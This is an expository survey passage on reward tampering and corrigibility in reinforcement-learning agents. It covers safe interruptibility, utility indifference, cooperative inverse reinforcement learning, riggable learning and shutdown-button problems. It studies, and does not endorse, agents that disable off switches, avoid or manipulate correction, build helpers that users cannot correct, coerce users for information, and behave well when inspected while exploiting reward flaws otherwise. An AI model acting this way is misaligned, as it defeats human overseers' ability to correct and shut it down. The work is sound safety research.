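At the next step, the TI-ignoring agent plans again using the reward parameters current at that point. It has to predict future states but not future reward functions. The two parameters on the rocks-and-diamonds board have four possible combinations. A TI-considering agent works out its later choices under each combination, while a TI-ignoring agent plans under only the current one.

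The causal influence diagram for step 1 therefore has a single decision-maker, which picks both A₁ and A₂ to maximise rewards scored by Θ₁. The state S₃ is hypothetical, because in reality the agent will pick A₂ according to Θ₂. The diagram has no link from Θ₂ to A₂, so it lacks the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R(S₃; Θ₁) that gave the TI-considering agent its incentive.

As with the TI-considering agent, the assumptions that the reward function is private and state-based rule out every other route from Θ₂ to a reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude in Claim 3 that, under these two assumptions, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, including by preserving it.

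The third assumption, that the reward function is uninformative, rules out the case where a TI-considering agent flips a parameter to learn from how the user corrects it. A TI-ignoring agent does not expect to see the correction, so the assumption is unnecessary here.

### The user in the way

Everitt and colleagues report that on the rocks-and-diamonds board, an optimal TI-ignoring agent gathers diamonds as intended, leaves the parameter cells alone and does not avoid the user. The board's layout explains much of this behavior.

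| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | Agent | Wall | Goal | Goal |
| Row 2 | | User | | | |
| Row 3 | | | Diamond | Rock | |
| Row 4 | Rock parameter | | | | Rock |
| Row 5 | Diamond parameter | | | | |

The agent first tries to collect rocks because its reward parameters are initially reversed. To push the nearer rock up into the goal area, it has to stand below it, in row 4, column 4. The quickest route there takes five moves and begins with a step down onto the user's cell. Going round by the left-hand column takes seven. This detour would delay both rocks by two steps, which loses 4 points, and the TI-ignoring agent sees no benefit in it, so it steps down. The user then corrects the parameters. At its next step the agent makes a new plan and goes for the diamond, before it has touched a rock. The TI-considering agent takes the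 detour, giving up 4 points to avoid the correction.

The good outcome depends on the user standing on the agent's route. If the user stood one cell to the left, in row 2, column 1, the agent would walk past and put both rocks in the goal area, like the TI-considering agent. Similarly, it leaves the parameter cells alone because they lie in a column it has no need to enter. If the quickest route to the diamond crossed the diamond parameter's cell, the corrected agent would walk over it, flip the parameter to −1 and lose its reason to fetch the diamond.

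### Indifferent, but not willing

Claim 3 rules out tampering as a means to reward, but the agent may still tamper as a side effect, and it has no reason to help with its own correction. Suppose a robot receives reward updates by radio, and the receiver drains a battery the robot needs for its work. A TI-ignoring robot would switch the receiver off to save power, since it places no value on updates. If the receiver used no power, the robot would leave it on but would not repair it if it broke. The robot would also accept a forged update as readily as a genuine one.

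So the design works best where the user can correct the agent without its help, either by walking up to it or by sending an update that it has no practical reason to block. The agent then only has to be indifferent to the correction. If the agent has to come for the correction, as on the board, whether an indifferent agent gets corrected is a matter of chance.

The agent's indifference also covers only its own reward function. Suppose it builds a second robot to help it collect rocks. The helper's reward function is part of the state of the world, and the agent predicts that fewer rocks will reach the goal area if a user corrects the helper. It therefore has an incentive to build a helper that the user cannot correct. Claim 3 does not exclude this, because the incentive arises through the state rather than through the agent's own Θ.

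These weaknesses resemble those of the "ignorant" agent of 2016, which plans in the same way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues concluded then that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. The 2021 analysis can recommend this design for correctable agents because its assumptions differ. The 2016 analysis measures performance by the agent's initial utility function, which it assumes captures what the designer wants, and lets only the agent change that function. Any change that affects behaviour is then a loss, and an agent that does not foresee the loss is unsafe. In the 2021 model, the initial function may be wrong and the user may correct it, so a change can be an improvement.

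They also differ in whether a modification reduces the agent's reward. In the 2016 model it doesn't, so an indifferent agent may install a terrible goal just by breaking a tie badly. On the board, reaching a parameter cell takes time, and even a small loss of reward is enough to keep an indifferent agent away. This doesn't protect the reward function when a damaging change involves no loss or lies along the quickest route. The 2016 conclusion therefore still holds for accidents, and a designer who chooses a TI-ignoring agent has to guard the reward function by other means.

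### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Everitt and colleagues took the idea of ignoring later changes from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which studied a human operator's power to override a learning agent. In the paper's example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. The designer wanted the robot to bring in the boxes from outside, but the interruptions teach it to prefer staying in.

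Orseau and Armstrong treat interruptions as changes to the agent's behaviour so that they don't become part of the task. When an interruption takes effect, the agent temporarily follows a fixed *interruption policy*, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. An agent is *safely interruptible* if the policy it follows when it isn't interrupted eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. This must hold for every interruption policy and every rule for when to interrupt. Early in learning, a call to interrupt must sometimes fail to take effect, or the agent might never explore what lies beyond the point of interruption. The chance that a call takes effect then rises towards 1.

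Whether an algorithm meets this definition depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Suppose an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, and γ is the discount on future reward. Two common algorithms move their estimate towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest estimated value of any action in s′.
- SARSA: r + γ × the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes in s′.

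If the operator forces the agent's next action, SARSA includes the forced action in its estimate, but Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and SARSA is not. Their counterexample has two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for 0.9 per step or take 1 and move to the second, where it can earn 1 again unless the operator forces it to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, moving on is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Once at least half of the interruptions take effect, moving on is worth at most 1.75, so SARSA learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. *Safe SARSA* is safely interruptible because it replaces the forced action in its estimate with one drawn from the agent's uninterrupted policy.

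Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the property for an idealised, uncomputable agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being overridden. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies safe interruptibility for several agents that learn side by side.

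The definition describes the policy that an agent eventually learns but, as Everitt and colleagues point out, does not specify the agent's incentives. It also assumes that the operator has designed a correct reward function, an assumption that fails in reward tampering. Orseau and Armstrong note that ignoring interruptions is the wrong goal if they are scheduled. For example, an agent that the operator stops every night at 2 a.m. should prepare its work for the pause, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

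### Which algorithms respond to modified actions

Langlois and Everitt generalised this analysis in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). They extend a Markov decision process with a function P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary process this probability is π(a | s). A difference between the two can represent an operator's override, a safety constraint or a damaged motor. P can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects the policy before letting the agent proceed.

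A learner can respond to such modifications in two harmful ways. It may steer towards states where they matter less, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it may adopt a policy that avoids triggering them, for instance by looking harmless when inspected. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions, so it does neither. The same holds for *virtual SARSA*, which works like Safe SARSA. *Empirical SARSA*, which uses the action actually carried out, accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the present one, so it can have only the incentive to steer towards states where modifications matter less. Methods that compare whole policies by the total reward they collect, such as evolution strategies, can have both incentives.

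The proofs for Q-learning and the two forms of SARSA apply to algorithms that keep a separate value for each state-action pair and try every pair infinitely often. The proof for empirical SARSA also requires that a stable solution exists, which is not always the case. Under these conditions, virtual SARSA ignores modifications even though it is *on-policy*, meaning that it evaluates the policy it follows. This contradicts an earlier hypothesis that the decisive factor is whether an algorithm is on-policy or *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about a different policy.

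Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on slightly simplified versions of two of DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
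|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaves well in both worlds, because the insensitivity that stops an agent from fighting its off switch also stops it from noticing that it is damaging itself. A designer can still get the right behaviour in both by choosing which changes to hide from the learner. If the whisky world records the action the agent intended, the random stumbling becomes part of how the world responds, and Q-learning should learn to avoid the bottle. This works only when the modification depends solely on the agent's choice in the current state.

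A third experiment shows how sensitivity to oversight can affect an agent's behavior. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the other one. In simulation, completing the task earns a reward of 0 and exploiting a flaw earns 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and, if it exploits the flaw there, aborts the real task with a penalty of 3. The average rewards below follow from these rules and include the honest policy for comparison.

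| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended in the same policy. Evolution strategies received the most reward by behaving well under test and exploiting the flaw in the reward function where that increased reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual SARSA are still preferable because the supervisor always catches them and so discovers the flaw.

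These results make Q-learning look like a natural TI-ignoring agent, as Everitt and colleagues suggest it may be, but the reward function is fixed in these experiments and only the actions change. If Q-learning were trained on observed rewards on the rocks-and-diamonds board, it would still learn that flipping a parameter leads to more reward. Using Q-learning determines only what the agent assumes about its later actions. To get a TI-ignoring current-reward-function agent, a designer would also have to score the agent's experience with the present reward function.

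### Objections from the corrigibility literature

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with interventions that its creators consider corrective. They studied an agent with a shutdown button and asked for more than the absence of resistance. As Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their requirements, the agent must:

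1. shut down when asked;
2. not prevent people from pressing the button;
3. not press the button itself or cause others to press it;
4. ensure that any agents it builds also respect shutdown;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

One candidate solution was *utility indifference*. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would take control of the detonator or the person unless it was indifferent to the explosion. The usual way to make an agent indifferent is a compensatory reward. If someone presses the detonator, the agent receives enough extra utility to make up for what it loses.

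The compensation is hard to get right. Suppose a task is worth 10 on good days and 0 on bad days, the two are equally common, and shutdown is worth 0. If the compensation equals the average value of the days on which nobody presses the button, an agent can arrange for someone to press it on every bad day. It then earns 10 from the task on good days and 10 in compensation on bad days, instead of an average of 5, which violates the third requirement. Decision theorists call this "managing the news", because the agent makes its prospects look better without improving them. Setting the compensation to what that same day would have brought without a press removes the gain, but requires knowing what would have happened.

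A second problem is that even perfect compensation gives the agent no reason to maintain the button or to build shutdown into its helpers. If a press never changes the agent's total, the total does not depend on whether the button works. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch among the aims of this research, along with neither preventing nor causing a press. A TI-ignoring agent likewise has no reason to meet the fourth requirement, though it meets the second and third for its own reward function. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledged in *New paper* (2014), its announcement of the work, that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all of the requirements.

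Nayebi considers environments with a shutdown action that leads to a reward of 0 forever, a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a very high constant, and catastrophic states that still earn positive reward. He argues that no single reward function meets all five requirements in every such environment if the agent simply maximises the discounted sum of its rewards. The tampering premise concerns agents that maximise the reward they receive, and a current-reward-function agent would gain nothing from the high constant. But a TI-considering agent would still lose reward by being shut down wherever even catastrophic states earn positive reward.

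Nayebi's alternative gives the agent positive reasons to defer through five separate scores with very unequal weights. The theorem concerns a one-round game between a human and an assistant in which neither sees the full state of the world. The assistant can act immediately, shut itself down, or wait for the human to either let it act or turn it off. The example weights below satisfy the theorem's conditions when the task score lies between −10 and 10 and any side effect lowers the impact score by at least 0.5.

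| Score | What it measures | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting down | 73 |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works | 43 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 42 |
| Low impact | A penalty, up to 1, for changing the prospects of a set of other goals | 41 |
| Task | Usefulness to the human | 1 |

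The assistant loses 2 × 73 = 146 points if it acts at once instead of waiting. It could gain at most 145 points by doing so, with 84 from truthfulness, 41 from low impact and 20 from the task. Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant therefore waits whenever it can, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and pursues the task only within those limits. Unlike an indifferent agent, this one loses points if it damages the channel through which people can correct it.

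These guarantees depend on the scores being right. If the assistant learns them, Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure by C × (planning error + 4 × the largest error in the total score), where C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. The example weights give C ≈ 3, so an error of 0.1 in the total score raises the bound above 1, where it guarantees nothing, even though the total ranges over more than 300 points. Wider gaps would lower C, but larger weights also magnify errors in the scores they multiply.

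Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other. The proof that this design benefits the human on average assumes that the human switches the assistant off whenever acting would be worse than stopping, and that stopping is not harmful on average. The first assumption is demanding because the human has to judge every action the assistant proposes. Another theorem extends the result to many steps and to assistants that create other agents, with a bounded probability of failure, but it does not cover an assistant that an attacker has altered. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, though checking this over a fixed number of steps is feasible.

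## Agents that learn the intended reward function from people

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections because it ignores them when planning, but this also prevents it from preparing for them. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, it might push a rock into a corner of the goal area, where it cannot be retrieved, one step before the user explains that rocks are unwanted. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that plan for corrections without manipulating them. These agents use the user's updates as input to a learning process that tries to infer the intended reward function, Θ⋆. In what Everitt and colleagues call *uninfluenceable learning*, the agent's actions cannot change what this process will conclude on average, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it.

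### Learning as a cooperative game

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two problems with having a robot adopt the reward function it infers from watching a person. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee should not end up wanting coffee itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if no robot were there, teaches the robot little about where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate.

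"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game between a human and a robot. The human knows the reward parameter θ and the robot doesn't, but both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. At each step they both see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot's objective is always the human's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although their objectives don't explicitly include teaching or learning.

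In one example, a paperclip is worth θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that every value of θ is equally likely at the start and the true value is 0.52. A human who acts as if she were alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot takes this as a sign that she values the two about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, the best pair of policies for the human and the robot does not have the human act as if she were alone.

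Without such teaching, a person's behaviour may not reveal what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" that arises when an action is best under two different goals. Suppose a perfectly rational person has k best actions under her true goal, all of which are among the m best actions under the other goal. If she picks one of her k at random, seeing it multiplies the odds of the true goal by only m/k. If both goals have the same single best action, the robot learns nothing by watching her take it.

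Finding the best pair of policies for the human and the robot takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces that computation by an exponential factor. It does this by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant, and it does not assume that she is rational. In the larger problems the method could solve, the human acted to teach the robot, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

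### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues treat the cooperative game as a case of *direct learning*. A direct learning agent tries to maximise R(Sₜ; Θ⋆), the reward under the intended function, although it knows neither Θ⋆ nor the rewards. It starts with a prior over Θ⋆ and updates it by Bayes' rule when it receives user data Dₜ, such as instructions, demonstrations or ratings.

The causal influence diagram no longer has a row of implemented reward functions. Instead, a single node Θ⋆ points to every reward and to every piece of user data. No arrows lead into Θ⋆, so the agent cannot tamper with it. The agent's actions and the state can still affect the data, as A₁ does with D₂, since what the user says may depend on what the agent has done. Dotted arrows run from the data to later actions.

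To find out what the agent would gain from this, Everitt and colleagues adapt their three assumptions. User data, like the reward function before, must be private and uninformative, and rewards must not depend on them. Every path from D₂ to a reward then passes through one of the agent's own actions:

A₁ → D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R(S₃; Θ⋆).

The information rule for causal influence diagrams applies here because all the agent's decisions serve the same objective. Any instrumental goal the agent has for D₂ must therefore be to make it more informative, and D₂ can only be informative about Θ⋆. This gives Claim 4, that under these assumptions the only instrumental goal a direct learning agent may have for the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function.

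On the board, suppose that the agent initially gives probability 0.8 to the user wanting rocks (+1 for each rock, −1 for a diamond) and 0.2 to the reverse. It also knows that the user tells the truth when visited. Its options, in reward per step once everything is in place, are:

| Plan | If the user wants rocks | If the user wants diamonds | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the rocks without asking | 2 | −2 | 1.2 |
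| Push the rocks into corners, then ask | 2 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Ask first, then collect | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |

The direct learning agent visits the user first. It would make a 10-step detour to do so if it had more than 30 steps of reward left, since 1.8 × (n − 10) exceeds 1.2 × n when n is above 30. The TI-considering agent would make a detour to avoid the same visit. The direct learning agent also has no use for the parameter cells, because flipping one gives it no information about the user's wishes. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent would not update its estimate on a source it knows to be untrustworthy.

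This agent would also repair a broken radio receiver, which a TI-ignoring robot would not do. It would have a reason to check whether an update came from its manufacturer or an intruder.

These advantages depend on the agent predicting what it will learn. For each simulated future, the algorithm from Everitt and colleagues works out what the agent would believe after seeing all the data in that future, and uses that belief to score it. They warn that a shortcut, scoring every simulated future with the best estimate of Θ⋆ from the data so far, produces a TI-ignoring agent. In the example, that estimate gives a rock 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points and a diamond −0.6, so collecting the rocks scores 1.2 whether or not the agent asks.

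### The reward function that would have resulted

Direct learning requires a model of how the user's messages depend on what the user wants. In the *counterfactual* design, the agent instead estimates what the implemented reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed policy, π_safe, rather than its actual policy, and maximises reward under that function. The designer picks a π_safe that should have little influence on the user.

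*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an envelope. Suppose somebody tells an agent to maximise the reward function that will be in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write its own function and put it in the envelope. If the instruction instead refers to the function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still do this, but it doesn't change the function it has been told to maximise.

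In the diagram, most nodes have two copies. One half shows what actually happens, including the implemented reward function Θ₂ and the agent's actions. The other half shows what would have happened under π_safe, including a counterfactual function Θ̃₂. Each reward, R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ), scores the actual state with the counterfactual function. No arrow runs from the agent's actual actions to Θ̃₂. The actual Θ₂ still matters because it reveals something about the user, and so about Θ̃₂, but it affects reward only through the agent's later actions. Claim 5 follows in the same way as Claim 4. If the implemented reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the only instrumental goal a counterfactual agent may have for it is to make it more informative about the counterfactual function.

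Suppose the agent has explored the rocks-and-diamonds board and learned how the user sets the parameters, and that π_safe walks to the user and stays there. The agent predicts that its reward function would reward diamonds if it followed π_safe, so it collects the diamond without needing to visit the user. Flipping the parameter cells would gain it nothing.

A counterfactual agent's behavior depends heavily on the choice of π_safe. If π_safe stood still in the starting cell, the user would never have corrected the parameters, and the agent would collect rocks even after a real correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore an actual update if the user would not have made it under π_safe. For example, suppose an agent's deliveries block a doorway and the user asks it to keep the doorway clear. Under a π_safe that delivers nothing, the user would never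 have made this request, so the agent has no reason to act on it.

The design also requires the agent to predict the counterfactual function correctly. Everitt and colleagues argue that it can learn to do this if the user updates the function in a stable way that is the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Both designs can require a lot of computation.

### Asking and forcing

Claims 4 and 5 are weaker than Claim 3, which rules out any instrumental goal for the reward function in a TI-ignoring agent. A learning agent may still seek information, and Claims 4 and 5 don't restrict how it does so. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences.

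In the board example, knowing what the user wants raises the agent's expected reward from 1.2 to 1.8 per step, so getting the answer 20 steps earlier can be worth up to 12 points. If the user is asleep, the agent gains as much by waking them as by any gentler method that takes equally long. The diagram represents asking politely and forcing an answer with the same arrow from A₁ to D₂.

A direct learning agent would avoid disturbing the user if it thought it sufficiently likely that the intended reward function penalises doing so. But on the board, every reward function the agent considers is about rocks and diamonds, so none penalises disturbing the user. The designer would have to include functions that reflect people's objections from the start.

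In return, a learning agent can prepare for several possible reward functions at once, which is why it keeps the rocks out of the corners until it has asked. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this kind of planning may make agents more careful about side effects in general.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues ask which learning processes an agent could manipulate. The agent has a history h of actions and observations, and a learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function R once that history is complete. The agent also has a prior ξ over the environments μ it might be in.

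A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is, and the history only helps the agent find out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a distribution η over reward functions, given the environment, such that for every complete history

P(R | h, ρ) = the sum over all μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent ends up with, in expectation over all possible histories, is the same for every policy, and *riggable* otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse need not hold.

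The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker function is easier to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, compared with 1 for the doctor function. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what it believes about its parents.

| The child's belief about the answers | Expected function after asking the mother | After asking the father | Type |
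|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

Under the last belief, the child picks its career by picking whom to ask, so it learns nothing. It is less obvious that the process in the middle row is influenceable. If it were uninfluenceable, there would be a fact about which career is right in the world where the mother favours banking and the father medicine. Asking the mother makes banking certain, so banking would have to be right in that world. But asking the father makes medicine certain, so medicine would have to be right as well, which is a contradiction.

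Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its reward function normally rewards a win for its own side. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the reward functions without swapping sides. White's and Black's functions each remain 50% likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

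The central theorem states that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions and the same optimal behaviour. This offers limited reassurance, because the theorem also applies to the chess agent, whose uninfluenceable counterpart would still swap and lose on purpose. The equivalence requires η to assign some environments strange mixtures of the original reward functions. In the middle row of the table, when both parents favour banking, η assigns one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. Uninfluenceable learning thus guarantees that the agent learns about facts, but the designer still has to choose relevant ones.

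A riggable process can also lead the agent to choose an action that scores lower under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that in the bottom row asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either function. The child still asks her and gets 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would leave it with the doctor function and a reward of 1. Yet asking him would have scored 1 point higher under both functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice, and that any riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

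They tested the example in a small gridworld with Q-learning, running each setting 1,000 times. The agent starts with money one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that asks nobody keeps an even mixture of the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent's π_safe goes to the mother, so her answer under that policy determines its reward function. They score both agents by that function.

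| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Its own estimate | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

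In the first row, the standard agent knows what its mother will say but has to walk over and hear it before the answer counts. In the second, it knows that asking would commit it to the doctor function, so it avoids asking. The counterfactual agent's advantage comes partly from the scoring, which treats the mother's answer as correct. The experiment is more informative about the standard agent, which either asks pointless questions or refuses to ask, depending on which earns more reward.

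The formalism of Armstrong and colleagues is close to that of Everitt and colleagues, who divide observations into states, which the reward function scores, and user data, which are evidence about the function. Everitt and colleagues' rule for estimating a function from data corresponds to ρ, and their Θ⋆ is one more unknown fact about the environment. But a result from their diagrams holds for every model with the same graph, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' definitions give an exact answer for one particular prior, and the same process can meet a definition under one prior and fail it under another. Everitt and colleagues describe uninfluenceable learning as having the same expected output whatever the agent does, which is what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues note that the direct and counterfactual designs also meet their stricter definition.

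### When the agent misreads a correction

A direct learning agent relies on its *likelihood*, the probability it gives to each possible message from the user under each possible Θ⋆. It never observes Θ⋆ or the rewards, so it cannot learn the likelihood from experience, and the designer has to supply it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the user acts roughly rationally towards the intended task. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption does not describe data the agent has corrupted, which need not resemble a rational choice.

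Suppose the agent on the board again gives probability 0.2 to the user wanting diamonds. The user does want diamonds and sends it a correction saying so. The agent will stop collecting rocks once its probability for diamonds exceeds 0.5. The table shows how it responds under three likelihoods if it treats repeated corrections as independent.

| Chance of this message if the user wants diamonds | If the user wants rocks | Belief in diamonds after one correction | Corrections needed |
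|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 7 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | No number is enough |

In the first row, Bayes' rule gives 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.83. The last row is sensible for messages from strangers. But if the user writes from a new address and the agent mistakes the user for a stranger, it will ignore a genuine correction however often the user repeats it. Claim 4 still holds for this agent, which has no incentive to tamper with the user's messages but keeps putting rocks in the goal area.

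A robot can also be right to ignore an order. A self-driving car, for example, should let its owner take over in the snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The paper proves that a robot that updates correctly on the orders and then does what it expects to be best never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two robots behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational.

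They also examined what happens when the robot's model is wrong. If the model includes features that don't matter to the human, the robot is more obedient than it should be but still outperforms a robot that always obeys. If the model leaves out features that do matter, the robot is less obedient and can do worse than one that always obeys. They recommend including too many features rather than too few.

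They found that a cruder robot, which ignores its prior and picks the preferences that make the orders most probable, can be more robust. Unlike the optimal Bayesian robot's choices, its choices don't depend on how rational it assumes the human to be. In the table above, this robot would switch to diamonds after one correction in both the first and second rows. It would still have no evidence to use in the third row.

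This robot nearly always obeys a first order if its model is right, so Milli and colleagues use first orders to test the model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks how often the action it would have chosen, based on each order alone, matches the order. If the match is poor, it obeys from then on. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the robot did better than one without this check when its model was missing features, and just as well when none were missing.

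Carey (2017) replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that these guarantees assume that the robot's beliefs are correct apart from its uncertainty about θ. In Carey's example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, and another is always worth 1. In one case in ten, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot believes that the first action is worth 2 + 52θ and takes it regardless of the human's orders or what it has learned about θ. The human loses 50 when θ is also 1, which happens in 5% of all games. These losses average 2.5 per game, and no game earns more than 2, so the human's expected result is negative whatever orders she gives.

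A shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by carrying on. If the programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action first and shut down a robot that disobeys. She gets 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 otherwise, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the human can shut it down, the faulty version takes it, and the expected result is negative again.

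Carey also found a gap in the trial period. Suppose the robot's model treats two different actions, one better and one worse, as the same action. The human always orders the better one, and the robot's predictions are always correct, so it passes the trial. It then acts on its own and always performs the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down after the trial.

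Everitt and colleagues accept both points. An agent does no harm by ignoring an uninformative update that is wrong, but an agent with a misspecified likelihood may misjudge which updates are wrong. Carey's sign error is harder to guard against than the misread message, because the robot may understand exactly what the human wants and still calculate that the opposite is better.

### Leaving the learning process open to change

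Everitt and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of design. The agent learns Θ⋆ by an uninfluenceable process and plans for what it will learn, but it ignores the possibility that someone will change the process. It evaluates futures by the predicted output of its current learning process, just as a TI-ignoring agent evaluates them by its current reward function. It therefore has no incentive to stop the user from replacing that process. If the agent on the board keeps ignoring corrections, the user can install a process that always outputs the current implemented reward function. This turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring agent whose reward function the user can set by hand.

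The combined design answers part of Carey's objection. Carey wanted a small, verified module that can override the agent's actions. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. The combined design removes the agent's incentive to damage the user's means of control, even if the likelihood is wrong. But like any indifferent agent, the agent has no reason to keep them in working order.

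Armstrong and colleagues observe that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance to avoid this. The combined design leaves such a process riggable, because the user can still change it and the agent could still influence the user's decision. But the agent does not expect to gain from this influence, because its plans assume that the process will stay as it is.

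## Tampering with what the reward function sees

The agents described so far all score states of the world, because the function R(S; Θ) takes the state S as input. A real reward function cannot access the state directly. It works from a camera image, a sensor reading or a log file, so an agent with no reason to change the function may still gain by falsifying its input. For example, a car may stop driving because a faulty GPS receiver shows it at its destination, even though its reward function is sound and unaltered.

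### The delusion box

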